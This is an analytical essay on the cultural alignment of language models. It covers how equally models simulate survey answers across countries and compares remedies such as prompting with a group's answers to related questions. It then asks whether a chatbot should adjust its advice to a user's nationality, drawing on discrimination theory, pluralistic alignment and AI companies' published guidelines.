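A method can improve a model's average accuracy mainly by improving its accuracy for countries it already represents well. Jian and colleagues therefore measured representational equality, which means that a model simulates different populations with about equal accuracy, even if those populations give different answers.

They tested nine open models on 160 World Values Survey questions in 59 countries. The models simulated 2,420 groups, each defined by country and two other details, such as age and income. Accuracy was 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the simulated and real answers, averaged within each country. To measure inequality, the researchers divided the standard deviation of the countries' accuracy scores by their mean:

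Coefficient of variation = standard deviation ÷ mean

If a model scores 0.80 for one country and 0.60 for another, the mean is 0.70, the standard deviation is 0.10 and the coefficient of variation is about 14%. If it scores 0.50 for both, the coefficient is zero, but the model is worse for both countries. The coefficient is therefore only useful alongside a measure of accuracy.

GLM-4-9B had the highest average accuracy (0.739) but a coefficient of 4.9%. ChatGLM3-6B was the most equal, with a coefficient of 2.9% and an accuracy of 0.675. Most models were more accurate for countries with higher income per person, more internet use and better-rated governments. Differences between countries in how much their people disagreed with each other did not explain this pattern. The researchers suspect that a major cause is having less training text about poorer countries, but their evidence is correlational.

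Iraq is an example of low accuracy. More than 95% of Iraqis said they trusted their family completely, compared with about 60% of Americans. GLM-4-9B predicted about 40% for both countries. On more than half of the questions, its simulated Iraqis answered more like real Americans than like real Iraqis.

The researchers then compared four remedies.

| Remedy | Countries | Effect on average accuracy | Effect on equality |
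|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting in the local language | 27 | Usually higher | Better or stable in four models; in the other four, the advantage moved to different countries |
| Adding a group's answers to three related questions | 59 | Higher in eight of nine models | Better in 35 of 36 tests |
| More training on text in the local language | 12 | Higher for all six languages on average | Uneven gains across countries and questions |
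| Preference tuning | 59 | Mostly lower | Mostly worse or unchanged |

Adding the group's answers to related questions to the prompt worked best. For instance, before asking about young Ethiopians' views on family, the prompt stated how the same group had answered questions about friends, religion and work. When the related questions were chosen by a simple keyword search, GLM-4-9B's accuracy rose from 0.739 to 0.768, and its coefficient fell from 4.9% to 2.6%. The method also improved accuracy and equality on a second international survey.

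Accuracy and equality did not always improve together. With the keyword search, Llama-2-7B became more equal (its coefficient fell from 4.3% to 2.5%) but less accurate (from 0.642 to 0.607). When Qwen2.5-7B expanded the search for related questions with its own ideas, its accuracy rose from 0.539 to 0.573, but it became less equal, with its coefficient rising from 4.5% to 7.2%. Jian and colleagues suggest that the model's assumptions led it to information that confirmed its existing bias.

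The effect of extra training on Arabic text also varied by country. Accuracy rose by 3.4% for Morocco and 0.9% for Egypt but fell by about 1.2% for Jordan. This is unsurprising if much of the text concerns some Arabic-speaking countries more than others.

Preference tuning lowered average accuracy in all 12 tests on Mistral-7B and the two smaller Qwen models, and it improved equality in only two of those tests. This result is compatible with the gains from *CARE* because the two studies used different preferences and measures. Jian and colleagues used general preferences about helpful and harmless answers, whereas *CARE* used local people's judgements about culture and measured how appropriate the answers were rather than how closely they matched a survey.

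All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may respond differently. Value personas and related answers also both require survey data from the population in question, which is a more lasting limitation. They can extend an existing survey to new questions, but they can't substitute for one in a country without survey data.

### Whether better alignment means less stereotyping

There is some reason to expect a model that matches survey results better to stereotype less. When researchers created the value personas, they told the model writing the sentences to avoid broader inferences, such as that someone who opposes homosexuality must be conservative in general. The predictions were less accurate without this instruction, so discouraging a stereotype improved cultural alignment.

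However, a model can also become better aligned by overgeneralising. Suppose 70% of people in a country say yes to a question, and a model says yes 40% of the time by default. If naming the country raises this to 95%, the error falls from 30 points to 25, but the model now overstates how many people say yes. Similarly, the answers of Cao and colleagues' Llama model moved closer to each country's answers but became more alike across countries.

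An evaluation can miss these problems if it uses questions that appeared in the training data or prompt, or if it doesn't compare the variation within countries.

| Method and source | New questions? | Variation within countries? |
|---|---|---|
| Value personas | Yes, 35, some closely related to the personas | Yes |
| Survey training (Cao and colleagues) | Yes, including a different survey | Yes, full distribution of answers per country |
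| Targeted training (Czolgowski and Iyasele) | Yes, but only one | Yes, by sex, age and education |
| Local preferences (Guo and colleagues) | Yes, including two other tests | No |
| Steering (Dang and colleagues) | New scenarios about the same ten values | No |
| Related answers in the prompt (Jian and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, full distribution of answers per group |

None of these six evaluations tested for evaluative stereotypes, such as a tendency to make Arab or Haitian characters poor. Researchers would need to compare the characters in a model's stories before and after applying a remedy.

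## Should a model infer values from nationality?

Even if a model could reproduce every country's survey results perfectly, its developers would still have to decide when it should use them. Suppose a woman in Egypt tells a chatbot that her parents oppose the man she wants to marry, and asks what to do. The chatbot could give her the advice it would give anyone. Or it could assume that she shares the values of most Egyptians and adjust its advice to fit them. The argument for adjusting is short:

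1. Answers that fit people's values serve them better.
2. A person's nationality is evidence about their values.
3. A model that knows a user's nationality should therefore adjust its answers to it.

Both premises are partly true, but the conclusion follows only if adjusting to nationality also works better than the alternatives, such as asking users what they value.

### Whether answers should fit a user's values

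The first premise fails for factual questions. A user's country can change the correct answer for reasons unrelated to anyone's values. Wedgwood and colleagues give the example of whether a 20-year-old woman in the United States is old enough to drive. The answer depends on the law, so it should be the same whether the model is advising her, playing her or describing her. Similarly, Egyptian family law differs for Muslims and Christians, so the correct answer about an Egyptian woman's rights under it depends on her religion, whatever she thinks about marriage.

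The premise is more convincing for personal advice, which often has no correct answer apart from what the person wants. If the woman cares most about staying close to her parents, advice to ignore them could damage that relationship. But advice can fit someone's values without agreeing with their current view, and people sometimes ask for advice because they want a reason to reconsider. Other people's interests matter too. If a father asks how to make his daughter accept a husband, an answer that fits his values may harm her.

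It is also hard to infer what someone would want in a particular situation from their general values. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected value questionnaires and judgements about concrete situations from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The questionnaires only weakly predicted which values people put first in a given situation, and those priorities could reverse from one topic to another. Even if a model correctly inferred that the woman values tradition, it could still be wrong about how much tradition matters to her in this decision.

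### Nationality as evidence about one person

Nationality is weak evidence about an individual's values, since most of the variation in values lies within countries. It may be even weaker for someone seeking advice about a conflict with local expectations, because people who ask are not a random sample of the population. Suppose 80% of women in a country would put their parents' approval first, and 10% of them and 40% of the others would ask a chatbot about marrying against their parents' wishes. The women who ask would then come equally from both groups, 8% of all women from each. Only half of them would put approval first, even though the national figure of 80% is accurate.

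A model may not know which community a user belongs to. Someone writing from Cairo could be a German engineer or a Sudanese refugee. When Yao and colleagues recruited participants, they considered no single attribute sufficient to establish a person's community, so they looked at nationality, ethnicity, country and length of residence, main language, family background and the culture people said they identified with.

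Statistical discrimination means treating individuals according to statistics about their group, as insurers do when they charge young drivers more. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), argues that generalisations are unavoidable, because even evidence that seems to concern one individual relies on them. A doctor interpreting a patient's test result relies on what the same result meant in other patients. Benjamin Eidelson, in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), argues that someone who uses group statistics can still treat people as individuals, but must give reasonable weight to evidence of how those people have shaped their own lives.

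On Eidelson's view, the woman's statement that she wants to marry this man should count for much more than the average view in Egypt. Blum's example of the teacher and the Latino student supports the same conclusion. Philosophers usually discuss cases in which someone loses a job or a loan, whereas adjusting a chatbot's advice is meant to help the user. But a woman who has to explain that she does not share her country's majority view could still reasonably feel misjudged.

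### Asking instead of guessing

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, contains a general rule for such cases. The model should weigh the cost of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. In symbols, asking is better when:

Probability that the assumption is wrong × cost of the mistake > cost of asking

If 70% of people in a country hold a value, a model that assumes everyone there holds it will be wrong about 30% of them. Asking is better whenever a mistake is more than about 3.3 times as bad as an extra question. A model can reasonably guess which units to use in a recipe, but a wrong assumption about marriage could easily pass that threshold.

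The model could usefully ask about the situation itself, such as what the woman fears would happen if she went ahead. Asking whether she is "traditional" would reveal less, because Yao and colleagues found only a weak link between questionnaire answers and concrete priorities. The model can also state its assumptions instead of asking, for example by saying what it would suggest if her parents' support mattered most to her and what it would suggest otherwise.

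When a model asks people what they want, they may not know, or they may give the answer they think is expected. The model may also make poor use of what it learns, as several models did after the simulated conversations in Zhong and colleagues' experiment.

### Minorities, dissenters and migrants

If a model cannot ask users about their values, adjusting its answers to the majority view in their country may still seem better than ignoring that view. When 70% of a country's people hold a value and the model's default answer suits only the other 30%, adjusting it gives more people an answer that suits them.

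This count doesn't show who the remaining 30% are. Someone who disagrees with most of their compatriots about religion often disagrees with them about family and sexuality too, so the same people would repeatedly get answers that don't fit them. They may also be the people who need a chatbot most. A gay man in a country where most people condemn homosexuality may have nobody else he can safely ask, and a model that adjusted to the national average would repeat the judgement he already hears from those around him.

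A model also can't safely guess a migrant's values from the average in either their country of origin or their country of residence. Some migrants left because they disagreed with the values around them, and others hold on to those values more firmly abroad.

### Giving everyone the same answer

The opposite position is that a model should ignore nationality and answer everyone alike. This keeps national stereotypes out of its advice, makes its behaviour easier to predict, and appeals to a sense of fairness. OpenAI instructs its models not to show preference based on demographic details when they help people make decisions, unless the law or the context requires it. In OpenAI's example, a model must give the same proof of Pythagoras' theorem the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria.

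The main objection to giving users of every nationality the same answer is that advice about marriage, unlike a proof, has no culturally neutral standard, so the same answer fits some populations better than others. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) put 55 World Values Survey questions to Claude Sonnet 4 without naming a country. The model's answers correlated most strongly with those of Germany (0.86) and the Netherlands (0.85). The United States ranked 14th (0.77) and Libya last (0.28).

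Pourdavood also reports that on most questions, Claude's position was more extreme than any country's. This is less striking than it sounds, because a country's average can reach 10 on a ten-point scale only if everyone there chooses 10. A model that answers 10 will therefore be above every national average even if millions of people agree with it. The study also used the questions on which countries disagree most, which makes the differences look larger than they would across the whole survey.

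Pourdavood then turned the questions into requests for advice. In one, a father from a traditional family asks how to respond to his 19-year-old son, who has just told him he is gay. Pourdavood tested each request both without a location and with an added sentence placing the user in one of 12 countries, including Egypt. Naming the country changed how Claude framed its advice but did not measurably change the values behind it.

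Someone who favours equal treatment could welcome this result, while a critic could object that Claude gives everyone northern European advice with local details added. The experiment cannot show which view is right. Many requests described the user's circumstances, which should matter more than a country's name. The scoring also rated each reply on a survey scale, so it could have missed practical differences, such as a warning about the son's safety in a country where he might face arrest.

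Models built for a particular language or country are not yet an easy solution. Wedgwood and colleagues asked Jais-2-8B, a small model built for Arabic, to forecast the answers of Egyptians, Jordanians and Moroccans. They compared each model's forecasts with its default answers in English. On average, Jais's forecasts were 0.022 further from the survey results than its defaults were, while GPT-5.4's were 0.114 closer than its own defaults.

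### Pluralistic alignment

Research on pluralistic alignment aims to make models serve people with conflicting values. It offers options beyond giving everyone the same answer or giving each country its own. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of pluralism.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views a society considers acceptable. The woman in Egypt might read the arguments for waiting, for asking a relative to mediate and for marrying anyway. The model could give everyone this same answer, which would favour one culture less openly than a single recommendation does. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train even a single small model to do this, whereas an earlier system had to combine the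 output of several models.

Deciding what counts as reasonable is difficult. Many people in one country may think a bride needs her father's consent, while most people in another find the idea unacceptable. If developers apply their own society's standards, the model still defaults to that society's values, only less visibly. A list of options may also be little help to someone who wants a recommendation.

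A steerable model adopts a particular perspective when directed to. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) places both cultural alignment and personalisation in this category. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes steering in terms of explicit user attributes and associates it with users' control over the model. On that reading, a model should follow Egyptian custom if the woman requests it. The case is less clear if she only mentions where she lives, because the model would then be inferring her values from her location.

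A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a target population does. This makes little sense for advice. If 70% of Egyptians favoured waiting, two women with the same problem could receive opposite recommendations by chance.

Yao and colleagues argue that individual preferences alone cannot determine how to act in social situations, because appropriate behaviour also depends on relationships and shared expectations. They therefore consider cultural communities a necessary level between universal values and personal ones. This is a good reason for a model to take into account what people around the user are likely to expect, but not for it to assume that the user agrees with them.

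### What AI companies tell their models to do

Under OpenAI's rules, its models should mostly give context rather than guess a user's values. On moral questions such as euthanasia, they should generally describe laws, social norms and "varying cultural perspectives" without taking a side. But they should clearly call fundamental human rights violations wrong.

The rules allow a model to use a person's location. In one example, a user who has said they are in the United States asks whether all lives matter. The model answers yes and adds that people have used the phrase to reject the Black Lives Matter movement. When someone asks the same question in Korean, with no sign of an American context, the model simply answers yes. Location and language affect which background information is relevant, but not the moral answer.

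These rules come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI updated the document in December 2025 and August 2026, and the changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* do not mention culture or nationality.

OpenAI's plans for national versions of ChatGPT are more ambiguous. Its *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot for students in Estonia and includes "reflecting cultural norms and values" among the aims of local adaptation. OpenAI also promises that adaptation may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. That limit is clearer for a question about history than for marriage advice, where the order and emphasis of the considerations may matter more than any fact.

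Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, describes helpfulness as caring about users' deep interests and intentions rather than pleasing them, and as treating them as adults who can decide what is good for them. Both ideas count against simply repeating the majority view of a user's country. Askell and Carlsmith, the constitution's main authors, generally prefer good judgement to strict rules because rules cannot anticipate every situation, but they acknowledge that judgement is less predictable and harder to evaluate. Outsiders therefore have to test how Claude adapts to different cultures, as Pourdavood did.

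### Marriage advice, opinion polls and asylum interviews

In the marriage case, a national average is most useful as information about other people. It may help the woman anticipate how relatives or neighbours will react, even if she disagrees with them. The model should give it little weight once she describes her own family, because her parents, like her, may differ from the average.

In a simulated opinion poll, by contrast, a model should take nationality into account, because the aim is to estimate the distribution of opinion in a national population, such as Egypt's. Distributional pluralism is the right standard here. Yao and colleagues found that models' simulations still had too little diversity and disproportionately reflected particular subgroups, so a minority could be missing from the results.

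Even an accurate poll shows only what people think. Wedgwood and colleagues stress that matching a survey more closely does not make a model morally right. Johnson (2026) similarly argues in *Measuring the Machine* that evaluations should show whose values a model expresses, not prescribe which values it should have.

Unlike polls, practice asylum interviews such as those in the US Department of Homeland Security's pilot often need to simulate people who differ from the majority in their country. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people who fear persecution because of their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group, and many applicants are in danger because of such a difference. If 5% of a country's people reject the official religion, a simulation based on national percentages would make only one practice applicant in 20 a dissenter, and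 one based on majority answers would include none.

Officers who trained on such characters might learn to expect typical citizens and to doubt a real applicant who did not resemble one. This would harm an applicant who had never used the model and could not correct its assumptions. Designers of these exercises should base the simulated applicants on the range of real asylum cases, and use national averages only to portray the society the applicants have fled.
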